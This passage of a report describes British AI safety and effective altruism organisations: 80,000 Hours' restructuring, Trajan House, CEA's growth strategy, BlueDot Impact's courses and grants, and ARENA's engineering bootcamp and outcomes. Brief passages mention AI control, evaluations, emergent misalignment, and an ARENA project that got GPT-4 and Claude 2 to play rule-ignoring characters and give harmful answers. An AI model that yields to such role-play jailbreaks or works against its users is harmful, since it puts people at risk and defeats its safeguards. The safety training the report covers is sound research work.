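80,000 Hours now consists of two British organisations. 80,000 Hours Limited is a non-profit company that runs the website, podcast, job board and advising, and 80,000 Hours Foundation is a charity that receives donations and owns the intellectual property. 80,000 Hours explained that it needs the company because some of its work, such as advising someone who is considering a job at a for-profit company, falls outside what the Charity Commission considers clearly charitable. It also needs the charity because donations to a company that is not a charity get much less favourable tax treatment.

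Seven people sat on the two boards when 80,000 Hours announced them:

| Member | Board | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Konstantin Sietzy | Company | Deputy director of talent and operations, UK AI Security Institute |
| Alex Lawsen | Company | Senior program associate, Open Philanthropy |
| Joshua Rosenberg | Company | Chief executive, Forecasting Research Institute |
| Emma Abele | Company | Former chief executive of METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems |
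| Anna Weldon | Both | Chief operating officer, CEA |
| Susan Shi | Charity | General counsel, Effective Ventures, about to join CEA |
| Katie Hearsum | Charity | Chief operating officer, Longview Philanthropy |

All three trustees of the new charity had therefore worked for Effective Ventures or an organisation it had housed. Weldon had also sat on an Effective Ventures board, and Lawsen had managed 80,000 Hours' own advising team. A new charity needs trustees who understand its work, and they are easiest to find among former colleagues. But this meant that 80,000 Hours left the old charity while staying close to people who had run or worked with it. Only Sietzy came from government, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for the British state, is the kind of employer that 80,000 Hours might recommend to the people it advises.

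### Trajan House

Effective Ventures opened Trajan House, its office in central Oxford, in 2021. Early tenants included two university institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, as well as GovAI and Our World in Data, which publishes research and statistics on global problems. Both institutes have since closed, and GovAI and Our World in Data have moved out.

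CEA took over the building in August 2025. By the first half of 2026 its main tenants were CEA and Forethought. Individuals from 80,000 Hours, Longview, Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute (which campaigns on risks from AI) and OAISI (the Oxford AI safety group) also had desks there. Visitors could work in the building for a few days or weeks, and people from different projects could meet over daily lunch in a large cafeteria.

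Forethought left Effective Ventures in February 2025 and no longer presents its work as the promotion of effective altruism, but its researchers share a building with CEA. 80,000 Hours separated from Effective Ventures a month later and still has people in the building. Parts of the Oxford network therefore remain under one roof despite their legal separation, but some of its institutes have closed.

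CEA is committed to effective altruism but gives desks to a student group that avoids the name. It does not ask users of the building to adopt the label. It wants people who are working seriously on the world's largest problems, including researchers in established fields and those exploring what a good future after AGI might look like, and work on AI safety fits that purpose.

Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) also recorded £9,091 in the year to June 2025 for desks and room bookings for OAISI, from a donor not named in its accounts. In 2026 CEA was looking for three to five more organisations to fill its space, and it advertised the rooms for fellowships and bootcamps. An office in central Oxford with meeting rooms would appeal to OAISI whoever ran it. Someone with a desk at Trajan House probably knows effective altruists, but the desk is only weak evidence that they are one.

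The building's description has also become broader. In its accounts, Effective Ventures described it as a place for promoting ideas, research and giving in "effective altruistic causes". CEA now advertises an office for people working on humanity's most pressing challenges. Under that description, an AI safety researcher can book a desk without joining any organisation or movement.

### CEA keeps the name

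CEA's board was open to other directions when it was looking for a new chief executive, but Robinson committed the organisation early in his tenure to a "principles-first" approach. This means promoting effective altruism's way of deciding what to work on rather than any single cause. CEA explained the decision publicly in August 2024, seven months before 80,000 Hours announced its turn to AI.

In March 2025, Robinson and Howie (2025) reaffirmed that choice in *Stewardship* and set out a strategy for 2025 and 2026. CEA would stay in one piece and keep its name, and they ruled out "becoming an AI org".

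CEA had cut its spending by 24% in 2024 and had deliberately not tried to grow the movement that year. Now it wanted growth, partly because more members would mean more donations and more people in useful careers. Robinson and Howie also thought that growth would show funders and potential recruits that effective altruism had recovered from FTX. They wrote that the movement had spent more than two years in a "defensive crouch" and had let its critics define it. Since most people knew little about effective altruism, CEA still had a chance to shape their opinion. Robinson and Howie hoped that a better reputation would let effective altruists work elsewhere without hiding their ideas or associations, giving them one less reason to call themselves "EA-adjacent".

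Engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA) programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, depending on how deeply people were involved, far above its targets of 7.5–10%, according to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). Spending on comparable activities rose by only 0.4%. That year's London conference drew 1,596 people, the most of any EA Global. Some of the growth came from holding more events, since CEA ran nine of its introductory EA Summits, up from three. The figures count people who used CEA's programmes, and nobody knows how many of them will give money or change career as a result.

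Improving the name's reputation proved harder. CEA aimed to have seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three, after hiring five people and losing three. It found that damage to the brand, "real and imagined", made some candidates nervous about the job. Public opinion seemed to have stabilised, but CEA did not claim the credit. It had more success with people who already knew the movement. After a CEA staff member published an April Fools' post mocking people who call themselves EA-adjacent, one reader said she had been reluctant to put effective altruism on her CV, was embarrassed by her reluctance, and had applied to work at CEA. This is a single anecdote, reported by CEA itself, of the change in attitude it was hoping for.

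A former manager at one of CEA's funds, who left in March 2026, objected to the whole approach, arguing that FTX had damaged trust as well as the brand, and that better publicity cannot settle whether a movement deserves trust. A campaign to tell a positive story about effective altruism may also conflict with the movement's commitment to accuracy. Robinson and Howie had called for messages that were both honest and positive. That is possible when the news is good, but CEA will sometimes have to choose between the two.

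For 2026 CEA set a lower growth target of 10–15% to prepare for faster growth from 2027. It was also preparing for a Netflix series about FTX called *The Altruists*. CEA remains committed to the name "effective altruism", but it expects to relaunch its Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for many early careers in AI safety, with a different scope and a new name.

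## BlueDot Impact: from Cambridge reading groups to an international course provider

Jamie Bernardi helped to found BlueDot Impact after receiving a research grant, and the organisation now makes similar grants. It is better known for its free online courses, which more than 10,000 people have taken. The courses began in an effective altruism group in Cambridge. BlueDot moved to London in 2023 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026.

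### From Cambridge to London

In late 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a group that met to discuss a paper or a blog post. Nobody had decided whether it was for beginners or experts, so keen newcomers got lost and stopped coming, while the experts learned little. Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge talked about this with Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind, and Ngo offered to write a syllabus. Early in 2021 he and Evan Hubinger tested it on ten people who ran AI safety groups around the world.

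That summer EA Cambridge let anyone apply for the course, AGI Safety Fundamentals. Erwan expected about 50 applications and received around 260, perhaps partly because so many people were in lockdown. He accepted 168, most of whom lived outside Britain. The format came from the "EA Fellowship", a discussion programme for newcomers to effective altruism. Erwan advertised the course through EA groups and AI safety mailing lists. He hoped, among other things, that more effective altruists would understand AI risk well enough to compare it with other problems.

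Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, the company behind EA Cambridge, also ran the next round in early 2022, according to *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme*. Demand kept growing, and in August 2022 Bernardi, Erwan and a third founder set up BlueDot with a seed grant from a foundation. Erwan had been executive director of EA Cambridge, according to Hear This Idea's *Episode 56*.

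BlueDot Impact's *About us* traces the organisation to "reading groups at the University of Cambridge" and does not mention effective altruism. It lists a 2022 course with 400 participants as BlueDot's first, although this appears to be the round that EA Cambridge ran before BlueDot existed.

In 2023, the year it moved to London, BlueDot expanded into AI governance and biosecurity. It taught a pilot course on pandemics to 100 professionals in medicine, public health and synthetic biology, according to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*. Bernardi told his old college that by the autumn of 2023 BlueDot was also teaching British policymakers working on AI regulation.

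For some years BlueDot used a different name for each subject: AI Safety Fundamentals, Biosecurity Fundamentals and, earlier, Alternative Protein Fundamentals, which covered substitutes for animal products. It later put everything under the BlueDot name, explaining that separate websites had split its technical staff's time. By late 2026 it still offered courses on AI and biosecurity, the two subjects that longtermists worried about most, but had dropped alternative proteins, the subject closest to effective altruism's concern for farm animals.

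### How fast it grew

BlueDot's timeline mixes yearly and cumulative figures without labelling them.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 400 participants in 2022 | One course |
| 900 people trained, listed under 2023 | Unclear |
| 3,500 people trained, listed under 2024 | Everyone trained so far |
| $25 million raised in 2025 | One year |
| Over 10,000 people trained by 2026 | Everyone trained so far |
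| $71 million raised | Total so far |
| $12.6 million granted | Total so far |

The 3,500 is probably a cumulative total rather than a single year's students, because BlueDot used the same number for everyone it had trained when it merged its websites. The 400 is slightly higher than the 342 places BlueDot later counted on its 2022 alignment course. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) A course on AI governance ran at the same time, which may explain the difference.

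BlueDot's funding and staff have grown faster than its student numbers. It had raised about $35 million by the time it described itself as based in London with a San Francisco office, and has since raised roughly the same amount again, for a total of $71 million. It had eight staff when it advertised for a head of operations shortly before opening the San Francisco office. It now has 20 and plans to have 50 within a year.

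In *Startup studio*, BlueDot Impact estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and argued that the world needed 100,000 by 2030. If everyone BlueDot has trained so far took such a job, they would make up about a tenth of that 100,000.

### How a course works

Most people start with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour introduction that requires no technical background. Applicants fill in a form and say when they are free. BlueDot tells them it cares only about what they will do next, not about their CV (BlueDot Impact, *AGI Strategy*).

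That is hard to judge from a form. After its March 2024 alignment course, BlueDot checked how it had rated the applications of participants who turned out to be strong. It had rated 20% of them "neutral", compared with 25% of all participants. The gap is small, so the ratings carried some information but not much. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* attributes the mistakes to good applicants being vague about how they would make a difference. BlueDot rewrote the form. It also reviewed a few applicants it had rejected and concluded that it had probably missed some good ones.

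Each of the five units takes about five hours. Participants spend three hours reading and writing, then join around eight others on Zoom for a two-hour facilitated discussion. They can do one unit a week or finish the whole course in five days, and they receive a certificate at the end. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes a 30-hour course of six units for people who already know roughly how language models work. A governance course takes about 40 hours.

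In 2022 BlueDot's founders had little idea who was doing the reading or attending the sessions, and they found facilitators by sending last-minute messages to people they knew. By 2024 participants marked each reading as done online, and BlueDot tracked attendance and broke up groups that had become too small, moving the remaining members to other groups. It had also hired "Teaching Fellows", who led discussions as a half-time or full-time job and had to pass a mock session first. Running a course had once taken one person three months, but by then it took about a fifth of one person's time.

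Participants in the early courses had the last four weeks for a project of their own, and many wanted more time or help. AGI Strategy now ends with a plan for what to do next. Graduates of the technical course can apply separately for a "project sprint", in which an expert helps them produce a piece of research or engineering. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* adds that they can apply for money for computing.

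BlueDot looks for promising people during its courses and introduces them to employers and to the organisers of research fellowships. It also funds some of them directly, though applicants for its grants need not have taken a course. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 1,359 "rapid grants" worth $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. These pay for small projects and events, and the application form takes about 15 minutes to complete. Eighty-four people have received "career transition grants", which average about $63,000.

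Applicants for a career transition grant submit examples of their work, a budget and an explanation of how their plans could help to prevent a catastrophe. BlueDot may interview applicants or contact a referee, and aims to decide in about two weeks. Recipients must work full-time on their career change and report every week. If they find a job early, they return the unspent money. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, the grants generally do not cover a master's degree or a doctorate, because most people have a more direct route into the field. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, paid for both kinds of degree in 2021.

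In 2022, a Cambridge student had to go to an EA group for a reading group, a careers charity for introductions and a grantmaker for funding, and each could turn her down. A student today can get all three from BlueDot. This is simpler, but it gives one organisation's judgement of her more weight.

### What the courses teach

Ngo's syllabus, *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), was mainly about technical research. It had an optional week on machine learning, seven weeks of discussion and a project. BlueDot has since divided this material between its entry course and its technical course, so a fair comparison has to include both.

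| Subject | Ngo's course, 2021–22 | BlueDot's AI courses, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | Why AGI is possible, and a forecast of when | What drives progress, and how it could speed up |
| Possible harms | AI systems with goals that nobody intended | Loss of control, authoritarian rule and biological attacks |
| Technical research | Human feedback, breaking up hard tasks, interpretability, mathematical theories of agents | Human feedback, oversight, interpretability, evaluations, control |
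| Governments and companies | One week | Much of the entry course, and a separate governance course |
| Careers | A project, and part of one week in the 2022 version | The last unit of the entry course |

The largest addition is material on harm that people do with AI. Ngo's students spent a week on why an AI system might learn the wrong goal and another on how such a system could cause a catastrophe. AGI Strategy still covers loss of control, but gives equal weight to dictators and engineered diseases. Readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* have included an essay on how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Another set of readings covers gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their work. Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like", which Ngo assigned to everyone, became optional reading in that set.

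The technical course has also moved closer to what AI companies do. It covers evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities, and control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its users. Ngo's course did not give a full week to either. It gave half a week to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was looking for a mathematical theory of how an intelligent agent relates to the world around it. BlueDot does not include that theory among the main topics it now advertises.

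The expected date of AGI has moved closer. Ngo's students read a very uncertain forecast that AI capable of highly important work would probably be feasible within four decades. BlueDot now advertises *AGI Strategy* with a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could surpass almost everyone at almost everything "shortly after 2027". The course outline also draws on the news, with a session on responding to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models.

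Both versions leave students some room for doubt. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, Ngo asked students for the most plausible ways AGI might never transform the world. When a former participant pointed out that the readings assumed AGI would have large-scale goals, Ngo agreed and added a paper that argued for this assumption. Of those who returned the feedback form after the summer 2021 course, 42% were more worried about AI than before and 5% were less worried. AGI Strategy now has a session on objections and another on the pace of AI development.

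Cause prioritisation hardly features in either version. Ngo's core readings began with AGI and then covered how it might go wrong. Many of his students had heard about the course through EA groups, where they had presumably already compared AI with other problems. The influence of effective altruism showed more in whose work was assigned. The core readings included three pieces by Open Philanthropy staff, one of them about its grants, and two by Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

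Some of this influence survives. An early 2026 version of AGI Strategy assigned "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and set aside 35 minutes for deciding which threats deserve priority. That exercise involves a little effective altruist reasoning, but only about threats involving AI. BlueDot tells newcomers that only a few thousand people work on the problem, an argument from neglect. It asks grant applicants what the money would change, a question about counterfactual effect. A student can learn these habits without hearing of effective altruism or considering whether a problem unrelated to AI might matter more.

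### What graduates go on to do

BlueDot's best evidence about careers comes from the early 2022 alignment course, which received 450 applications and offered 342 places. For BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, staff searched online for each of the 342 people and sent them a survey in January 2024. Only 18 were working on AI safety when they applied. By 2024, 123 (36%, though BlueDot gives 37%) were doing so more or less full-time.

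BlueDot attributes only part of this increase to its course. Of the 105 additional people, 85 already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them find useful jobs sooner and do them better. The other 20 had shown no such interest, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not have entered the field otherwise, though it counts all 20 in its conclusion. If all 20 are counted, the course brought in about 6% of the people it offered places to.

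At about £440 a student, the course cost roughly £150,000. Even 20 people would be good value, at £7,500 each. If the true number were five, they would have cost £30,000 each, still less than a year's salary for one of CEA's campus specialists.

Nobody knows what the 20 would have done without the course. ChatGPT came out later in 2022, and some people who had no interest in AI safety that January would have developed one anyway. BlueDot could have estimated roughly how many people enter the field without its help by also looking up the 108 other applicants for the same course.

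BlueDot now advertises a simpler figure, that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), which audited 17 programmes, objects that BlueDot does not define an impactful role, give the number of graduates or explain its method. The 25% cannot be compared with the 36% from 2022, which covers everyone offered a place, including those who dropped out, and allows them two years rather than six months.

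None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with rejected applicants. The audit suggests comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways. Many fellowships are too small to do this well on their own, but BlueDot has taught thousands of people and has a record of which ones it was unsure about. Bernardi, whom the audit quotes, was therefore too pessimistic in writing in 2024 that because students are already interested in the subject, "you'll never know the counterfactual".

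Someone from MATS, a research fellowship, replied that Coefficient Giving had evaluated MATS in detail without publishing the results, and had probably done the same for other large grantees. BlueDot's funders may therefore know more than the public does. That would be some reassurance about the grants, but it does not help a student decide whether to spend 25 hours on a course.

BlueDot also lists 25 organisations where its alumni work, including Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, NATO and *Time*. The list doesn't show that the course got them their jobs, because BlueDot has taught people who already worked at AI companies and in government. A job at Anthropic or OpenAI may also have more to do with making AI more capable than with making it safe.

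Completion figures are clearer, though older. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67% of participants in the June course attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project, compared with 71% and 36% in March. BlueDot rated 56% of the June projects as high-quality, so about 28% of participants produced one, up from 15% in March. In the summer of 2021, about 71% of participants had attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. At least until 2024, BlueDot seems to have grown without a much larger share of participants dropping out.

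### San Francisco and Britain

Most of BlueDot's staff work in London or San Francisco. The organisation remains legally British and has to warn American grant recipients that it does not issue the usual US tax forms.

The move makes little difference to someone in Britain who wants to take a course. Teaching was online from the start, and most participants already lived abroad when EA Cambridge ran the courses. Local groups can also teach the courses themselves, using BlueDot's discussion documents and facilitator training, as BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses 2026* explains. One applicant, who had hosted a day of an AI safety hackathon in London, did not get a place on AGI Strategy. In *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, they invited others to work through the syllabus with them.

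More of what follows the courses takes place outside Britain. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* advertises an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco from February 2027, with flights, housing and food included, for people who have decided to work on AI safety full-time and want to learn about the whole field. Another programme brings pairs of friends or colleagues to the city for a week to decide whether to start an organisation together, and offers up to $200,000 in funding. Erwan also advises would-be founders in the San Francisco Bay Area through MATS.

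A British graduate can still apply for all of these. But someone who spends two months in California meeting employers and possible co-founders may well stay there, especially since most of the leading AI companies are nearby. BlueDot had also been planning to host founders for longer periods. If the people most likely to start organisations go to San Francisco, some will probably start them there.

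BlueDot also directs people to Britain. It lists eight fellowships that its technical graduates might apply for, and four of them (ARENA, LASR, ERA and Pivotal) are based in London or Cambridge. A software engineer in Brazil or India can take the BlueDot course at home and then come to Britain for further training. Someone who has learned what the technical problems are but cannot yet run the experiments might go to ARENA next.

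## ARENA: training research engineers in London

Research engineers build and run the experiments that AI researchers need. In AI safety, they must be able to train a neural network, examine how it works internally and test what it can do. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a free, full-time, five-week bootcamp in London that teaches these skills to people who can already program. It is much smaller than BlueDot, having taught fewer than 200 people in person over its first eight runs.

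### From five participants to 571 applications

Callum McDougall founded ARENA and has since worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The first run had only five full-time participants. The second took place in early summer 2023, in a rented office in Moorgate that ARENA shared with MATS. In their report on that run, O'Rourke and McDougall (2023) argue that universities were far behind the state of the art. Some participants had taken degrees that never mentioned transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. ARENA put together its own syllabus, drawing on an online course by the researcher Jacob Hilton and on Redwood Research's machine learning bootcamp.

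| Run | Dates | Applications | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | May–June 2023 | Unknown | At least 16 |
| Third | January–February 2024 | Unknown | 11 |
| Fourth | September–October 2024 | About 350 | 33 |
| Fifth | April–May 2025 | About 350 | 28 |
| Sixth | September–October 2025 | About 280 | 27 |
| Seventh | January–February 2026 | About 370 | 29 |
| Eighth | May–June 2026 | 571 | 27, of whom 26 finished |

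For its third run, ARENA moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that has hosted it since. A new team took over for the fourth run, tripled the number of places and added a week on evaluations. ARENA has aimed for about 30 participants per run since then, so it has become harder to get in as applications have increased. It accepted roughly one in 11 applicants in 2024 and one in 16 in the early summer of 2026. ARENA scheduled a ninth run for October and November 2026.

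Many more people have used the exercises, which are free online. By the time of the 2023 report, over 300 people had joined a group to study them remotely. Six of the 15 people in one MATS group ranked them among their three most helpful resources. According to OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, Oxford's ARBOx bootcamp also teaches ARENA material and expects applicants to know the basics of AI safety already, for example from BlueDot's course.

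ARENA has changed how it describes these imitators. In 2023 O'Rourke and McDougall discussed whether "other EA groups" could run similar programmes, and some of those interested were effective altruist organisers who had attended a conference in Berlin. By 2025 ARENA was writing about "external programmes". The change may reflect who was asking as much as any wish to avoid the effective altruism name, since by then many of the groups that might want the material were AI safety groups.

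### Who gets a place

ARENA chooses applicants mainly for their technical ability, especially in Python programming, and for how likely they are to work on AI safety rather than on AI development in general.

ARENA needs the second criterion because most of what it teaches is useful both for making AI safer and for making it more powerful. For example, participants learn how to train a language model to give the answers that people prefer. This can make a chatbot less likely to help with a crime, and it also makes a better product. When the 2023 report appeared, one reader commented that ARENA seemed to have trained a group of potential "capabilities researchers", meaning people who make AI more powerful. Someone who had taken the course replied that they might take such a job. They would have preferred to work on safety, but had been partly or wholly without funding for several months.

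That participant would presumably have met the criterion when they applied. ARENA can judge what applicants intend, but it cannot predict which jobs will be available when they finish, and safety jobs were scarce. It has kept some details of its selection process private to stop applicants from exploiting them, so outsiders cannot tell how well it judges intentions. Its reports on the fourth to eighth runs do not include the number of former participants who went on to general AI work.

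ARENA reduces the problem by advertising through narrow channels, including the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety discussion groups and its own mailing list, because it wants applicants who already know something about AI safety. A programmer who only wants a better-paid job in machine learning is less likely to see the advertisement, but so is one who would care about AI safety if someone explained it. ARENA leaves the latter to courses like BlueDot's.

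The job board also connects ARENA to effective altruism, but only loosely, because someone can find a bootcamp there without reading anything else on the site. ARENA does not publish how many applicants come through each channel. Those figures would help to show how many people still reach technical AI safety through an organisation with effective altruist roots.

### Applying in 2026

Applications for the eighth run opened on 24 February and closed on 8 March. ARENA expected the form to take about 90 minutes, up from 20 in 2023. The programme wanted people who cared about AI safety, could code well in Python and knew some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Applicants also needed a good idea of how they might contribute to the field and how the course would help.

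Applicants then took a coding test between 19 March and 5 April. In the two previous runs, the test had resembled the short programming puzzles that software companies set in interviews. ARENA interviewed the remaining candidates online from 6 to 10 April and announced its decisions on the 15th, which gave successful applicants about six weeks' notice. It had given less notice in 2024, and thought it had probably lost good people who could not get five weeks off work.

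ARENA gives the number of places it offered in 2026 as both 30 and 35. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because 27 people attended and another eight were selected but could not.

ARENA pays for travel, accommodation and meals, but not for participants' time. In 2023 it planned to give each person $3,000–4,500, from which they would pay for accommodation. The current arrangement is simpler for someone coming from abroad, but a person with a mortgage or children still has to manage for five weeks without pay, unless their employer keeps paying them.

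The 26 people who finished the eighth run were unusually academic. Twelve had a doctorate or were working towards one, in subjects as distant from AI as epidemiology and particle physics. Eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Only four had worked as software engineers for more than a year, whereas ten of the 33 participants in 2024 had more than four years' experience as software engineers. ARENA says it is not an entry-level programme. The typical participant in 2026 was a scientist changing fields or someone already in AI safety who wanted to become a better engineer.

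### The five weeks

Most days begin with a lecture. Participants then work through exercises in pairs, writing code together and calling a teaching assistant through a messaging app when they get stuck. At the end of the day they fill in a two-minute form that includes a question about how well they worked with their partner, and a program uses the answers to choose future pairs.

The first week is an optional introduction to neural networks, though all but two people took it in 2026. Participants learn PyTorch, the standard software for building networks, and how training adjusts a network to reduce its errors.

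In the second week, participants build a transformer and study what happens inside it. One exercise is based on a study of GPT-2, an early language model. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Participants work out which parts of the network produce the right name. They also use linear probes, which are simple tests of whether particular information can be read from a network's internal activity.

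The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Participants write two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, and then apply the same ideas to language models. They can reward a model for answers that people prefer, or for answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a sum.

The fourth week covers evaluations. Participants choose a danger to test for, write multiple-choice questions with a language model's help, and run them using software from the UK AI Security Institute. They then build and test agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out a task in several steps. The eighth run added material on AI control.

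In the last week participants do their own project, usually reproducing the results of a published paper and perhaps extending them. The projects in 2023 went much better than the organisers had expected. One group automated a way of getting language models to play characters who ignore safety rules, and used it to obtain harmful answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2. Several people continued their projects long after the course ended.

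The project week has also been a careers week since 2025, because participants in 2024 found the end of the course rather abrupt. In 2026, Matthew Wearden of MATS and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave talks that included advice on finding work. Participants could also speak individually to alumni working in AI safety.

The course moves fast. Some participants in 2026 got only about halfway through the interpretability exercises. Around ten of the 26 had some criticism of the lectures, mostly that they were rushed, while a similar number praised them. Opinion on pair programming varied even more. ARENA had also housed everyone 40 minutes from the office, in rooms without air conditioning, during a series of heatwaves.

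### How the syllabus changed

In 2023 the course included four days on training large models across many computers. This was perhaps the material most obviously useful to a company that wanted to build more powerful AI. ARENA dropped it as a separate topic, but mainly because participants found it poorly structured and wanted to build more of the software themselves.

O'Rourke and McDougall worried about helping AI companies. They put off writing material on several other areas of safety research, partly because good teaching material might also speed up work on AI capabilities. They also thought the course spent too much time on interpretability, which was popular with new researchers partly because courses like ARENA taught it so well.

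The course has since broadened. ARENA added evaluations in 2024, and after the seventh run it made what it calls its biggest expansion so far. McDougall wrote five new sets of exercises on what ARENA calls alignment science. One deals with emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Participants don't need to have weighed AI against other causes, such as malaria, to do this work, and cause prioritisation is not among the topics ARENA lists. They arrive having already decided to work on AI, or at least seriously considering it.

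### What participants say they learned

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills before and after the course, from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The table shows the averages for the four most recent runs with published results.

| Run | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (2025) | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 |
| Sixth (2025) | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 |
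| Seventh (2026) | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 |
| Eighth (2026) | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

The gains were similar every time, between 2.4 and 3.6 points. They were often larger when ARENA asked about a particular task. In the eighth run, for example, confidence in building a DQN agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9. Such answers are probably more reliable, because someone who has just built a DQN agent knows they can do it, whereas "reinforcement learning" is a broad subject and a beginner has little idea what a 10 would involve.

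Earlier results are hard to compare with these. O'Rourke and McDougall did not publish ratings from before the 2023 course. Of the 16 people who answered their final survey, 14 strongly agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job, and the other two agreed. In 2024 ARENA asked people only at the end of the course to rate their ability at specific tasks out of 7.

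Five weeks of full-time practice with expert help probably taught participants something, and the ratings are good evidence that they feel much more capable, but poor evidence of how much they improved. Some participants in the sixth run told ARENA that they had not known at the start how much there was to learn. If so, they had rated themselves too highly at first, and the figures understate their progress. In the eighth run, most participants thought their first ratings had been about right, but a sizeable minority said they had underestimated themselves, which would make the figures overstate their progress. Only two said they had overestimated themselves.

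Differences between runs are also difficult to interpret. The eighth group faced the toughest competition for places, but at the start it rated itself lower in reinforcement learning and evaluations than the seventh had. ARENA thinks this is because the eighth group contained many doctoral researchers from other fields, who were especially aware of what they did not know. That is plausible, but if modesty can lower a group's ratings by half a point or more, the seventh group's higher final ratings are weak evidence of greater skill.

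An objective test would avoid most of these problems. O'Rourke and McDougall wanted one in 2023, and suggested grading final projects on criteria such as originality, depth of understanding and code quality. ARENA's later reports still rely mainly on surveys. The programme could set a short practical exercise on the first day and a similar one on the last, which would take a few hours out of five weeks.

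### Learning the same material alone

Participants in the eighth run estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks on average to learn the material by themselves. ARENA compares this with the full five-week course, but the estimate covers only the four taught weeks, not the project. Compared with those four weeks, the course saved participants 5.6 weeks on average, by their own estimates.

| Topic | Estimated weeks alone | Weeks on the course |
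|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 2.6 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 2.4 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 1 |
| Evaluations | 1.3 | 1 |

Participants' self-rated skill rose most in the evaluations week, but that week also saved them the least time, about a day and a half. They seem to have learned a lot, but could have learned it almost as quickly at home. ARENA accepts this, and has known since 2024 that the week needed harder material. The reinforcement learning material seems a much better reason to attend the programme in London.

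The total has stayed between 9.3 and 10.8 weeks in each of the last five runs, but the figures for single topics vary more. Participants in the seventh run put the basics at 1.6 weeks, a week less than the next group did a few months later, which suggests that these are rough guesses. ARENA could check them by asking some of the many people who have worked through the exercises alone how long it took.

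The larger problem is that the question assumes people would otherwise have studied alone. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to study, and another doubted that they would have learned a tenth of the material by themselves. For them, the figure of 5.6 weeks is too low, because they would not have learned the material without the course. Others were about to start jobs or doctorates in which they might have picked up the same skills anyway.

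A reader of the 2024 report asked what the programme had cost, and another pointed to a £245,895 grant listed in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2024* (2024). If that grant paid for the whole run, each of the 33 places cost about £7,500, or £1,200 for every week of study saved. That is a lot to pay just to save time, but it is cheap if the course turns even a few people into AI safety researchers who would otherwise have done something else. ARENA replied that it was among the most cost-effective programmes of its kind because it paid no stipends and chose its participants carefully.

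### Jobs

On the last day of ARENA's eighth run, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began, so ARENA did not get them hired, though it may have made them better at those jobs.

Another six were applying for particular jobs, eight were looking for openings, and five planned to look later. The last participant intended to work where AI safety overlaps with biosecurity. Two of the six applicants said their applications had come about because they were at ARENA and LISA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither had yet been offered a job.

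Earlier runs ended in much the same way:

- One participant in the 2023 run soon joined an evaluations team at OpenAI, and another reached the final round of interviews at DeepMind.
- Four people in the fourth run had full-time jobs lined up, though ARENA did not say when they had received the offers.
- Eight in the fifth run had confirmed positions, but most had them before they arrived.
- In the sixth run four had confirmed positions, some perhaps continuing existing work. One more had found a part-time job through ARENA, and at least two others had begun applications as a result of the course.
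- Nobody in the seventh run reported a confirmed new job. Four were in hiring processes, one of them because of the course, according to ARENA.

This does not show that ARENA fails to help people find work, because few people get a new job within five weeks of starting a course, and a survey on the last day will miss almost everyone who gets one later. ARENA says that former participants have gone on to work at Apollo Research, METR and the AI Security Institute, to join fellowships such as MATS, and to start their own organisations. But it does not say how many, and some of them would have done so anyway. Liza Tennant, who took part in the fifth run, later joined Google DeepMind, but she already knew enough about reinforcement learning to give a guest talk on it to her own group.

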